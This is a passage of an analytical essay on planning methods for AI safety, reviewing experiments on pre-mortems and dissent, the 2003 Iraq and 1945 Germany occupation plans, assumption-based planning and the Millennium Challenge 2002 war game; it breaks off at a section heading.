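Someone renovating a bathroom can find a forgotten step by going through the list in an unusual order, because they know most of the steps, carry out or supervise all of them, and can tell when the work is done. A developer who needs a reliable way to detect deception in AI models can't find missing steps this way, because nobody knows yet what the steps are. The developer can still write "detect deception" in the right place on a backward plan and feel that the way to the goal is clear.

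The questions about obstacles had the same limits. Wiese and colleagues asked about extra steps, problems and interruptions in the planner's own task. They had no reason to ask whether a rival would speed up in response, or whether one fact could make several steps fail at once. They leave group planning and planning for the distant future to later research. They expect backward planning to help most with distant projects, where people are usually most optimistic. But Boulton found no gain in motivation for long-term visions, and Ünlü found no significant gain in confidence at six months.

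The finding about finishing times may still be useful to an AI company. Engineers who plan backward from the date when a safeguard has to be ready may set a more realistic schedule, or finish sooner, even if they have no records of similar projects.

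## Experiments on pre-mortems

Experiments provide fairly good evidence that people who imagine that a plan has failed become less confident in it and usually think of more reasons it might go wrong. The evidence that the plan then turns out better is much weaker. In the largest set of studies, people who had imagined failure did no more to prevent it than other participants.

### Klein's procedure

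Klein meant the exercise for the start of a project, when the team can still change the plan. It goes like this:

1. The leader makes sure that everyone knows the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, each person works alone and writes down every reason for the failure they can think of.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person in turn reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, until the team has recorded them all.
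5. After the meeting, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein says many projects fail because people keep their doubts to themselves during planning, so he asks especially for reasons for failure that they would normally think impolitic to mention. At one very large company, an executive explained the imagined failure of a billion-dollar environmental project by saying that interest had faded once the chief executive retired. McDermott (2023) remembers a kickoff meeting that Klein ran when she was a new graduate. She felt she had to say something insightful to show that she belonged, and in a pre-mortem people do that by finding a fault in the plan.

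In another of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners of air campaigns. One member, who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting, said in the pre-mortem that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. People in the room knew both the problem and the solution, and only needed an occasion to speak. An AI safety team may also need to discover dangers that nobody has thought of, which is harder.

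### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein's article cites a single study, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989). According to Klein, they found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that Mitchell and her colleagues only counted the reasons people gave, without assessing whether they were any good. People who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as possible.

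Others have repeated Klein's version. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a guide from the contractors who run US Department of Energy sites, says the method raises project teams' ability to identify risks by up to 30%. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study of how clinics help patients stop smoking, restates the figure as a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. A reader of either would expect a pre-mortem to find real dangers more reliably, but the 1989 study showed only that people produced longer lists.

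That finding was also about certainty, and a planner can treat success as certain just as easily as failure. Someone who plans backward from a success she treats as certain might also think of more reasons why her plan worked. The 30% figure is therefore not a reason for her to imagine failure instead.

### Students, engineers and cadets

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the pre-mortem directly in 2010 by asking 178 university students to assess a plan for dealing with an H1N1 influenza epidemic. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, lists the five conditions as a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a critique, and a control group. According to Collins, the pre-mortem reduced students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

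The experiment had no real epidemic to compare with these ratings, so nobody can tell whether the less confident students were also more accurate. The recovery is just as hard to interpret, because people may feel better after writing down a solution whether or not it would work. If an organisation only wants its staff to be less sure of themselves, brief training may be quicker than a pre-mortem. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

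In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop and his colleagues came closer to testing whether a pre-mortem finds real dangers. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to fit a proximity fuse, which sets off the explosive near the target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The researchers based the plan on a real project that had run into serious problems nobody foresaw. They randomly assigned people to teams of four to six, trained each team in either pre-mortems or brainstorming, and gave the teams 45 minutes to list risks and recommend changes.

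A panel of senior academics then scored the listed risks for creativity and plausibility, and counted a risk as high quality if it scored above 70 on both. Pre-mortem teams found significantly more of these risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at naming the dangers that had surprised the people on the real project.

This is the best evidence that a pre-mortem can uncover something true as well as new. But only 51 people used the pre-mortem and 50 brainstormed, so each method had only about nine to twelve teams. Gallop also used a single project, which was already known to have gone wrong. On a project that had gone smoothly, the same long lists would have been mostly false alarms, and a manager deciding which warnings to spend money on doesn't know in advance whether her project will go wrong.

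Auditors got a similar benefit. Dickinson describes an experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa in which 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms looked for ways a client might commit fraud. The auditors identified more fraud risks, and better ones, with a pre-mortem than with brainstorming.

Only one of these early experiments measured how well people carried out their plans. *Premortem light* (2016) reports on 48 army cadets at Michigan Technological University who worked through six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the rest. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans, got stuck on one idea less often and made significantly fewer errors, and they took no longer overall. The researchers later expanded the sample to 52 cadets and again found that teams made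 fewer errors and got stuck less often with the pre-mortem.

Every team used both methods, so the result can't be due to stronger teams happening to get the pre-mortem. But it comes from only a handful of teams at one university, and their mistakes showed up within minutes, because a cadet who forgot a rule committed a foul that everyone saw. An AI developer who overlooks a condition may not find out for years.

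The pre-mortem's advantage also shrinks when it is compared with another method that starts from failure. Researchers at Michigan Tech compared it with a method in which people consider the worst case. Among 72 people who each evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of solutions and reasons for failure. Among 82 people who evaluated a more complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. The methods led people to different kinds of reasons in both experiments, so a team might learn more by using both than by repeating one.

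### Imagining failure and imagining success

None of those studies compared imagined failure with imagined success, which is the comparison that matters most for backcasting. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022), in *Problems with Premortems*, made it in three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in all. (In a preregistered study, researchers commit to their analysis before they collect the data.)

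| Task | People | Paid according to results |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting basketball playoffs | 937 | yes |
| Predicting fantasy football results | 708 | yes |
| Meeting a personal health goal | 615 | no |
| Solving anagrams (pilot) | 85 | yes |

Participants first made a prediction or set a goal. Some then imagined that it had gone badly and listed at least two reasons why. Others imagined that it had gone well, an exercise the researchers call a "preparade", and explained why. A third group imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, and a fourth did no exercise. Each study used three of these four conditions. Participants then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing their prediction.

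Gandhi and colleagues found that imagining failure lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. People who imagined failure also attributed more of the outcome to things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less to their own skill or effort. But the groups did not differ in what they did to improve their results.

Participants were randomly assigned what to imagine, so the groups were on average equally skilled and faced the same uncertainty. People who predict basketball games have good reason to blame luck, since they can't influence the players, but that was equally true in every group. The exercise itself must have changed their explanations. Gandhi and colleagues treat the change as a self-serving bias, in which people take credit for imagined success and excuse themselves for imagined failure.

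The shift towards outside causes partly helps an AI safety planner, because it turns her attention to the rivals and governments that a backward plan tends to leave out, but it can also give her an excuse. People at Anthropic gave two reasons for rewriting its safety policy, competition from rivals and flaws in the policy's design, and the company could fix only the design flaws on its own.

Some versions of the exercise exclude outside causes. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* tells teams to discard any scenario they cannot control, such as a natural disaster. That saves time on a small project. In an AI plan, it could remove the conditions that nobody is responsible for, such as a government's willingness to act on a test result. A team could instead list those conditions separately and ask who controls them and what the plan should do if they go wrong.

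The finding on action is more worrying, because a warning is useful only if someone responds to it. But Gandhi's participants worked alone on small tasks, whereas in Klein's procedure a whole team gives its list of problems to a manager whose job is to change the plan. Dickinson describes a study by Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford of 187 undergraduates in six classes. Teams that held a pre-mortem became better at seeing one another's point of view and took steps to improve their results. The cadets also worked in teams. A pre-mortem may therefore help more when several people have to agree on what to change, but nobody has tested this by giving the same task to individuals and teams and measuring what they did next.

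Klein has complained about how people use his method. Gandhi and colleagues cite an unpublished 2019 manuscript by Klein, Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson about the misuse of pre-mortems on Wall Street.

A smaller experiment helps explain the gap in confidence. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott asked 53 students to consider a university's plan to respond to a possible security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. Some students imagined that the plan had completely failed, some imagined that it had completely succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most among those who imagined failure, and only that group differed from the control group.

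So imagining success left students about as confident as they would have been anyway. Anderson and colleagues likewise found that picturing success did not make students think their goals more likely. If the same holds for AI planners, backcasting may create less overconfidence than critics fear, but leave in place any that the planners already had. But Keysor and colleagues averaged fewer than twenty students per group, so they could easily have missed a modest increase in confidence.

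Planners can also imagine success and look for obstacles in the same meeting. *Tackling upcoming projects* (Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues, 2023) tested an "event preview", in which team members discuss five questions: what they expect, what result they want, what could help, what could get in the way and what they will do about it. In the experiment, 119 teams of three had to solve as many puzzles as possible in a fixed time, and teams that held a preview did better than teams that didn't. The experiment didn't compare previews with pre-mortems, and the benefit might have come from any of the five questions or simply from talking before starting.

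### Assigned dissent and real dissent

A pre-mortem asks everyone to argue against the plan, including people who like it. A much older technique gives that job to one person, the *devil's advocate*, who has to oppose the group's preferred choice whatever they privately think. Charles Schwenk reviewed the experiments on this technique in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary of his results, people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't.

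Valacich and Schwenk report much the same for groups in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*. In dialectical inquiry, one side defends the plan and another argues for a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Earlier research had found that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did better than groups that relied on expert advice without organised disagreement.

Charlan Nemeth doubts that role-play can replace a person who really disagrees. In an earlier experiment, a devil's advocate seemed mainly to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Groups knew that the first kind privately agreed with the position they had to argue and that the second privately disagreed with it, but did not know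 what the third believed. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the three.

Nemeth and Schwenk used different comparisons, so both can be right. An assigned critic may be better than no critic and worse than a sincere one. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that assigned and sincere dissent can work together. In their study, groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options. Groups were less prone to keep putting money into a losing one when their members had disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate.

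This helps to explain when a pre-mortem should work. The man who knew about the slow laptops sincerely doubted the plan, and the exercise gave him permission to say so. If everyone on a team believes in the plan, the members can only pretend to doubt it. AI safety researchers who have chosen to work at the same company may share many of its assumptions, and the staff who most doubted those assumptions may have left. One remedy comes from Savannah River, an American nuclear site whose teams have used pre-mortems since soon after Klein's article appeared. EFCOG recommends that pre-mortems include "wild card" members, who are experienced people with no direct connection to the project.

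Another remedy is to spend more time on the exercise. Klein's participants write for a few minutes. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people spend several days writing out why their decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. She thinks this is about as close to real dissent as an organisation can get without a real dissenter.

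### What a pre-mortem leaves out

The team can only list failures its members can imagine. The records from Savannah River give a rough idea of how much they miss. In 39 pre-mortems, teams identified 1,232 risks, or about 32 in a typical three-hour meeting. Later, project staff reviewed each part of the work, such as design, construction and testing. Of the 425 risks that ended up on the projects' official registers, the pre-mortems had found 313 (74%) and the later reviews added the other 112.

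Serious risks made up about the same share of both groups, so the pre-mortems had also missed roughly a quarter of the serious ones. The 74% doesn't show that pre-mortems are the better method, because they came first, when the obvious risks had not yet been listed. EFCOG also didn't track which risks later happened. The engineers involved knew how to build and run nuclear waste facilities. A team planning for AI systems more capable than any that exist would probably miss more, and a later review would have no established list of parts to check.

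EFCOG advises holding the exercise early because people feel less guilty about criticising a plan before anyone has done much work on it, but they also know less about the project then. Dickinson proposes a second session halfway through, a "midmortem", because earlier research on eight teams found that groups were most open to changing course around the midpoint. The idea suits AI plans whose later steps are still vague, though Dickinson tested it only by collecting feedback from 14 business students.

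The leader also decides what counts as failure. If she announces that an AI system has caused a catastrophe, participants have little reason to mention a world in which every safeguard worked but a small group used obedient AI systems to seize power. Savannah River's teams partly avoid this problem by including the first period of operation in the exercise, because a plant can open on schedule and then prove very hard to run. An AI team could do the same by supposing that it had met every milestone and regretted the result.

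Teams following Klein's procedure don't estimate how likely each failure is. Suppose a team imagines that all three routes in the earlier example, which share a condition, have failed. If the condition is 50% likely to hold, it is the cause in 99% of the cases where all three fail, so the pre-mortem exposes a weakness that planning from success hides. But if the condition were 90% likely to hold, it would still be the cause in 93% of those cases. The team would tell much the same story either way, although the chance of all three routes failing is 50% in the first case and 11% in the second, so they can't learn from the pre-mortem how likely the condition is to hold.

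Later versions add a ranking. The Alliance for Decision Education has teams score each scenario from 1 to 10 for likelihood and for impact, then concentrate on those with the highest totals. At Savannah River, members can vote for the three risks that worry them most. Ranking helps a team decide where to start, but the scores are guesses made by the same people who wrote the list, just after imagining disaster.

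Listing only failures can also push a team towards a plan that is too timid. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used pre-mortems in government, warn that participants may water down or delay a strategy in a futile attempt to remove every risk, and that a plan with very little risk may also have little to gain. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a forecasting prompt that tells a language model to suppose the consensus forecast was badly wrong, and to explain first how it could have been too high and then how it could have been too low. Similarly, a planning team could also ask how its plan might prove too cautious.

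Miller and Rosenblum also worry that leaks could skew public debate and weaken support for a strategy, so they held their sessions in a trusted group and kept no written record. AI companies have similar reasons for secrecy. But without a record, nobody outside the room can check whether the team acted on what it found, and new staff can't learn which dangers their predecessors foresaw.

Finally, a pre-mortem has no opponent who can respond. A team might write that its pause failed because a rival sped up, and decide to announce the pause six months ahead so that the rival can join. The rival might instead use those six months to hire the team's engineers.

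## Military plans for after victory: Iraq in 2003 and Germany in 1945

The planners of the 2003 invasion of Iraq did have an opponent, and their forces defeated him in about three weeks. Looters then stripped most of Baghdad's public buildings, an insurgency began, and American troops stayed until December 2011. *After Saddam* (2008), a RAND study for the US Army by Nora Bensahel and her colleagues, examined why the United States was so unprepared. It found that many officials had thought about the aftermath, and some had predicted it quite well, but the invasion went ahead on more hopeful assumptions.

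### What the Iraq plan took for granted

The United States planned the Iraq campaign in four phases: gathering support and moving forces into place, weakening Iraq's defences, defeating the regime, and stabilising the country. General Tommy Franks, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, told President George W. Bush in December 2001 that the last phase would take years. He set its end point as a representative government that could keep order and defend its borders in a country without weapons of mass destruction. But the planners had not worked out in detail how to get from defeating Iraq's army to establishing that government, and they relied on assumptions instead.

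| What senior officials assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The fighting would end cleanly, and Iraqi police and soldiers would keep order | Police and soldiers went home, looting began at once, and an insurgency followed |
| Iraqis would welcome the troops as liberators | Most did at first, but by June 2004 a large majority saw them as occupiers |
| Ministries would keep running without their top officials | The staff left, looters burned the buildings, and the ministries could not run the country |
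| Power, water and other infrastructure would need little repair | Bombing spared most of it, but sanctions had worn it out and looters wrecked much of the rest |
| The war would drive more than a million people from their homes | Few people fled, and most families had stored food |

The loss of order contributed to several other failures. Looters destroyed ministries and equipment that the air campaign had deliberately spared, and the violence kept reconstruction teams from working. Iraqis who had welcomed the troops grew frustrated that nobody was protecting them. The belief that Americans were liberators also made it harder to respond to the disorder. The Third Infantry Division reported afterwards that, because the United States would not call itself an occupier, commanders at first didn't impose curfews or take control of local government.

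Public order was another condition the plans left out. Franks wanted officials in Washington to "pay attention to the day after" while he ran the war, and those officials expected the Iraqi police to keep order. In January 2003, eight weeks before the invasion, the Defense Department set up a reconstruction office under a retired general, Jay Garner, whose staff expected the army to provide security. *Lighting the Eclipse* (Reese 2012) retells a conversation on the Kuwaiti border in which army officers asked an aid contractor what the plan for policing was. Each side had thought the other knew.

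The plan was also left unfinished. Franks had intended to keep bringing in troops, perhaps up to 250,000, until Iraq met his end condition. Instead, he and the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, stopped sending more when American forces entered Baghdad. RAND estimates that about 15,000 soldiers were then available to keep order among the city's 6.2 million people. That is 2.4 per thousand inhabitants, compared with 20 at the start of the peacekeeping operation in Kosovo.

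According to Reese, planners at the headquarters for ground forces had also counted on being able to recall the Iraqi army. In March, White House staff had recommended keeping regular army units in their barracks and using them for reconstruction. By May the soldiers had gone home, and the new occupation authority under Paul Bremer formally dissolved the army instead of recalling it.

The planners did prepare for some things to go wrong. They planned in detail for refugees and hunger, and built a camp for 50,000 prisoners that received about 6,200. They also sent troops to seize oil fields and dams before the regime could destroy them. RAND counts this as a success, but a conference speaker cited in *U.S. Military Operations in Iraq* (Phillips, Lauth and Schenck, 2006) was more sceptical. In one large southern field, the Iraqis had rigged only 22 of 250 wells with explosives and blew up nine,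 which suggests that Saddam Hussein had mostly chosen to leave the oil alone. The dangers that received troops and money were real, but they did not include the largest one.

Bensahel and her colleagues judge the assumptions no less reasonable than several gloomier sets that people could have chosen in 2002. The mistake was to prepare for only one outcome. In *Mission Not Accomplished*, Bensahel (2006) also blames optimistic assumptions and a lack of plans for alternatives, but she led the RAND study too, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

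### The warnings already on paper

Four years before the invasion, the headquarters that would run it held Desert Crossing, an exercise on what might follow Saddam's fall. Millennium Challenge 2002, a larger and better-known war game, was about the fighting itself. According to the Hoover Institution, more than 70 people took part in Desert Crossing, including staff from the State and Defense Departments and the Central Intelligence Agency.

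According to Strother's *Post-Saddam Iraq* (2006), participants in the exercise expected rival groups to compete for power and feared that Iraq would split along religious and ethnic lines. Some groups of participants predicted a period of widespread bloodshed. They also warned that restoring order might not be enough if Iraqis saw the new government as weak or as a tool of foreigners. General Anthony Zinni, who ran the exercise, wanted 400,000 troops for an invasion, about 240,000 more than Rumsfeld later approved.

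A second warning came from the Army War College, where a team began work in October 2002 and showed interim findings to military and State Department officials that December. In *Reconstructing Iraq*, Crane and Terrill (2003) list 135 tasks needed to rebuild the Iraqi state and say who should do each one at each of four stages. The tasks they considered critical for the military included securing the borders, running a police force and restoring water and electricity. RAND counts 70 tasks that would fall to the military alone in the first six months and another 28 to be shared with civilians. Together these make up almost three quarters of the list, so readers could see that soldiers would have to do most of the early work.

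Crane and Terrill drew many of their warnings from earlier operations. In Panama in 1989, planners assigned one military police battalion to run a detention centre, guard convoys and key buildings, and be ready to restore order. American forces broke up the Panamanian defence force, looting spread, and the battalion was overwhelmed. The planners of the Iraq war could have consulted the same record, but they based their plans mainly on their own campaign.

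The third warning came from inside the invasion force. In February 2003 a red team at the ground headquarters helped its planners test the campaign. Some of the planners concluded that it would produce conditions "at odds with meeting the strategic objectives". The campaign was designed to break every means the regime had of controlling Iraq, so its success would leave a gap in which criminals, former officials and foreign fighters could operate. The planners recommended guarding the borders, deciding which buildings to protect first, and setting aside enough troops to restore control.

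### Why the warnings did not change the plan

Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who commanded the ground forces, heard the red team's warning and left the combat plan as it was. He had too few troops to both fight the Iraqi army and hold the towns behind his advance, and the army was the more immediate threat. After the briefing, none of his staff again raised the idea of moving combat troops. McKiernan did order a separate plan for the aftermath, which went through 15 drafts by mid-March. But that plan still assumed that Iraqi officials would keep essential services going, and its troop estimate assumed that the local police would be effective.

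The red team found the danger and told the right commander, but the remedy required more troops, which only his superiors could send. That problem is harder to solve than a lack of imagination. McKiernan's staff had a better reason for inaction than the participants in the experiments by Gandhi and colleagues did, but the effect on the plan was much the same.

Politics kept other warnings from being heard. Supporters of the war tended to say the aftermath would be manageable and opponents that it would not, so once Bush had decided to invade, a warning could look like an attempt to stop him. The State Department had 17 groups of Iraqi exiles and experts studying the country's future, and they produced more than 2,000 pages. The department could not formally present the project to other agencies until October 2002, reportedly because of this suspicion. When the project's leader went to work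 for Garner, Rumsfeld had him removed. A planner could have used the papers to write a plan, but nobody had yet put the tasks in order or said who would do them.

Secrecy did similar damage. At the ground headquarters, only one officer below brigadier general could see the main war plan until October 2002. Garner's staff learned its contents shortly before the invasion, and found that most troops would drive straight to Baghdad rather than stay in the southern cities where the staff had meant to start work. Another military planning group sent its superiors ten basic questions in February, such as what law would apply in Iraq and what to do with its prisons, but received no answers. The National Security Council, which was supposed to settle disputes between departments, issued its guidance after the war had begun.

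Desert Crossing seems to have been forgotten after Zinni retired in 2000. When war looked likely, he called his old headquarters to suggest revisiting the exercise, and the people there told him they had never heard of it. Victor Renuart, an air force general, has said instead that planners considered its conclusions and rejected them because they called for more armoured divisions. Both accounts could be true of different people in a large headquarters. In either case, after Zinni left, nobody was responsible for the exercise who could insist that planners respond to it.

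### Planning for several kinds of German defeat

The American army of the 1940s made better use of its experience from an earlier occupation. Colonel Irwin Hunt, who had helped to govern part of the Rhineland after the First World War, reported in 1920 that the army had been untrained for the job and should prepare for it in peacetime. Between the wars, the government officially held that soldiers should not govern occupied territory, but the Army War College kept teaching from Hunt's report. Officers drew on it for a manual on military government that appeared in 1940, before the United States entered the war.

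In 1943, the British and American staff planning the invasion of France also began drafting Operation Rankin, a set of plans in case German resistance weakened or ended early. According to Citizendium's *Operation Rankin*, Case A was for a "substantial weakening" that would let the Allies land ahead of schedule, though Reese describes it as a rapid collapse. Case B was for a German withdrawal to pre-war borders, and Case C was for the occupation of all of Germany.

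Rankin, like the Iraq plan, started from victory, but its planners allowed for several kinds of victory and asked what each would require. They also kept revising their plans. In August 1944, after the landings in Normandy, they merged Rankin's three cases into one plan, which they later renamed Eclipse. The earlier plans had assumed a surrender, but the planners now expected the German army to make a last stand. On 25 April 1945, less than two weeks before Germany surrendered, Eisenhower's headquarters sent commanders a new version of a basic memorandum and told them to destroy the old one (SHAEF, *Operation ECLIPSE*, 1945).

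The planners first expected the occupation to begin only after the fighting ended. This proved wrong in September 1944, when American troops took Roetgen, the first German town to fall, and had to govern it while the war continued. Under Eclipse, commanders were to advance and occupy at the same time wherever conditions allowed. Battalions received a handbook on occupation duties, and divisions another with checklists for courts, food, schools and transport. Crane and Terrill credit the plan with predicting most of the tasks the troops would face. Within three months of the surrender, the occupying units had disarmed the German forces, cared for and sent home four million prisoners and refugees, and set up working local governments.

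Much still went wrong. The political leaders decided late what they wanted from Germany. The treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, proposed breaking the country up and reducing it to farming, and Nazi propagandists used his plan to warn Germans against surrender. The dispute held up the occupation orders, and two days before Roetgen fell, the army had to withdraw the proclamations it had printed because Washington objected to them. Eisenhower received the final version of his main directive a week after the war in Europe ended, and it still lacked instructions for administering the country.

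Redeployment to the Pacific and demobilisation also quickly cut the American force from 61 divisions to 10, in a zone with 19 million civilians. The army ran out of trained administrators and had to convert anti-aircraft, artillery and signals units to administration. Eisenhower wanted to hand over to civilians by June 1946, but the State Department did not want the job and avoided it until 1949. General Lucius Clay, who ran the military government, recalled that nobody had told him what the department's role would be.

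The German and Iraqi plans both relied on a civilian agency to take over from the army, and in both cases the agency was not ready. This did less harm in Germany because the army had prepared to govern and could continue doing so. Anthropic's first safety policy counted on similar help from governments. Planners who depend on someone else to take over need to know what they will do if that help is late.

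### How much the comparison can prove

McCreedy (1995) argued in *Planning the Peace* that Eclipse shows the value of giving staff time to plan an occupation. He wrote before the 2003 Iraq war, so he wasn't looking for a contrast with it, but he knew how Germany had turned out. Anyone who compares the two plans now knows both results, and can easily assume that every difference between the plans helped cause the difference in outcome.

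The two occupations differed in many other ways. The Allies had about two years to prepare to occupy Germany, while Garner had eight weeks to prepare for Iraq. The Allies also had far more troops, and were occupying a country whose army had fought to exhaustion and whose government had surrendered. In Iraq the army dispersed with many of its weapons, no government surrendered, and deep religious and ethnic divisions came into the open. Crane and Terrill praised Eclipse but thought that the interventions of the 1990s were generally a better guide to Iraq than the Second World War. In one of these, Haiti, they judged that the army had planned and performed well, but chaos returned soon after the troops left.

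Better planning might have changed little. At the conference that Phillips and colleagues describe, Douglas Lovelace of the Army War College said that one school of thought considered many of the problems in Iraq inevitable. He also warned that people tend to choose analogies they find compelling and then overlook how a new situation differs. Desert Crossing, a 1999 war game, gives some support to the view that the problems were inevitable. Thomas Blanton, whose research institute obtained the documents, said the exercise implied a failed state even with 400,000 troops, according to CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems*. If he is right, the exercise gave a reason not to invade at all, and no plan for the aftermath could have removed that reason.

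Officials also had equally serious warnings of mass flight, hunger, burning oil fields and chemical attacks, none of which happened on anything near the scale they feared. A planner in 2002 who took every warning seriously would have had to divide her troops among all of them.

### Assumption-based planning

Around the end of the Cold War, researchers at RAND developed a method for the US Army that helps a planner choose which warnings to act on. *Assumption-based planning* starts from a plan that already exists, including one that somebody has worked out backward from success, and has five steps:

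1. List the assumptions behind the plan, including those that nobody has written down.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing, so that the plan would need a major change if they were false, and vulnerable, so that they could plausibly fail while the plan is running.
3. For each of these, choose *signposts*, which are events that would show the assumption starting to fail.
4. Take *shaping actions*, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
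5. Take *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

The plan for Iraq depended on the assumption that the Iraqi police would keep order. At the ratio of troops to residents used in Kosovo, Baghdad alone would have needed 124,000 soldiers, and about 15,000 were available. The assumption was also vulnerable. The police belonged to the system of control that the invasion was designed to break, so they became less likely to stay at their posts as the campaign succeeded.

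A natural signpost would have been whether the police reported for work in the first towns captured. As a shaping action, the Americans could have promised before the invasion to pay every police officer who stayed on. As a hedge, they could have given particular units a list of ministries to guard and asked allies to send police.

Baghdad fell about three weeks after the war began, and one American division was still unloading its equipment in Kuwait when the main fighting ended. A signpost in the first week would have come too late to summon another division from the United States. But it could still have guided the commanders' decision about when to stop sending troops. Rumsfeld and Franks stopped when their forces reached Baghdad. Under a rule tied to the assumption, they would have kept sending troops until the police were back at work.

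This example is easy to construct because we now know that the Iraqi police left their posts. It doesn't show that a team using the method in 2002 would have picked the same assumption, or that its superiors would have provided the resources for the hedge. One military planning group estimated that securing Iraq would take at least 200,000 American troops, while senior officials hoped to have only 30,000 or 40,000 there by the autumn. The red team of February 2003 had in effect carried out the first two steps of the method and suggested some hedges, but the combat plan didn't change.

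Bensahel and her colleagues recommend a method close to backward planning, but more cautious. Military planners would start with the political result they want and work backward from it, while considering many scenarios, challenging even reasonable assumptions and building hedges into the plan. This advice draws on a single failure, Iraq, and a proper test of it would resemble Gallop's experiment with the torpedo fuse.

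Google DeepMind has already taken the first step by publishing the assumptions behind its safety plan. The plan clearly depends on one of them, that AI abilities will grow without large sudden jumps. This assumption is hard to protect with signposts, because the clearest sign that it had failed would be the jump itself. The company would therefore need to have its hedges, such as stricter limits on what a new model can do, in place before training the model.

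## War games and red teams

In Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military war game held that July, a retired Marine general playing the enemy sank 19 American ships in about ten minutes. The officers running the game restored most of the fleet and then took over his forces. A live opponent had found a weakness that the planners had missed, but the military lost much of the benefit by overriding him.

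### The attack on the fleet

*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reconstructs the exercise from interviews with most of the senior officials involved. Congress had ordered it, and US Joint Forces Command spent two years and $250 million on it. About 13,500 people took part, at 17 simulation sites and nine live training grounds. In the game, set in 2007, a blue team of 350 played the American forces, and a red team of 90 under Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper played a Gulf state resembling Iraq or Iran.

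The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", a concept in which superior information lets American forces win quickly. Its commander, General Buck Kernan, promised "free play" and said that red could win. Van Riper had reason to doubt this. In the previous year's exercise, the controllers had told him that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles. The blue commander never knew where the missiles were, but the controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them.

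Van Riper (2002) explained why he struck first in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*. In *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, Jones describes waiting 11 years for the government to declassify it. Van Riper wrote that blue's behaviour had persuaded him. The United States had announced a policy of pre-emptive attack, and blue had moved its ships into the Gulf and sent him an ultimatum with eight demands and a deadline. Blue had also ignored two attempts to open talks, so a commander in his position had nothing to gain by waiting.

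He sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his control towers signalled to aircraft with lights, so blue had little to intercept. According to leaks that the U.S. Naval Institute reported soon afterwards, his forces had made their movements near the American ships look routine, then attacked on a code word in the broadcast call to prayer. They fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft and rammed the fleet with speedboats full of explosives, and the fleet's losses included the aircraft carrier.

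Blue had anticipated some of this. Its intelligence summary of 15 July described red training for simultaneous missile strikes on a valuable ship. On 26 July red rehearsed with about two thirds of the planes it meant to use, and blue didn't react. A blue officer running a pre-mortem could have listed "red attacks first". But she would have had to work out for herself that the ultimatum made an early attack more likely. Van Riper saw this because he was the one receiving the ultimatum, while blue's planners regarded it as a step towards victory.

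### Faults in the simulation

Kernan gave the other side in a Pentagon briefing that September, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). The real ships had to stay in fixed lanes, clear of commercial traffic. The simulation moved the virtual ships to match, which put them within sight of the shore. The navy would normally fight from beyond the horizon, where its defences have time to work. The simulated defences had also begun firing at airliners and merchant ships, so the operators had switched some of the defences off.

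Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a sceptical blog post, found three conflicting explanations of the sinking and could not establish which was true. Van Riper might have used clever tactics, benefited from software faults, or, as one naval analyst claimed, given himself weapons he didn't have. The post notes that the 752-page official report never mentions the software explanation.

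Van Riper's report deals with one fault, but not one that Kernan described. Blue's simulated missiles couldn't shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer assessing the damage removed every hit by such a missile and found that blue would have lost only one ship fewer. He didn't recalculate the losses with the ships back over the horizon.

The loss of 19 ships is therefore poor evidence of what the navy would have lost in a real war, but better evidence that blue's staff had not prepared for a first strike. The blue commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, accepted this and called the defeat "a disaster, from which we all learned a great lesson". According to Zenko's summary, Joint Forces Command's final report also found that red had surprised blue largely because blue kept to familiar American tactics.

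### Restoring the ships and changing the score

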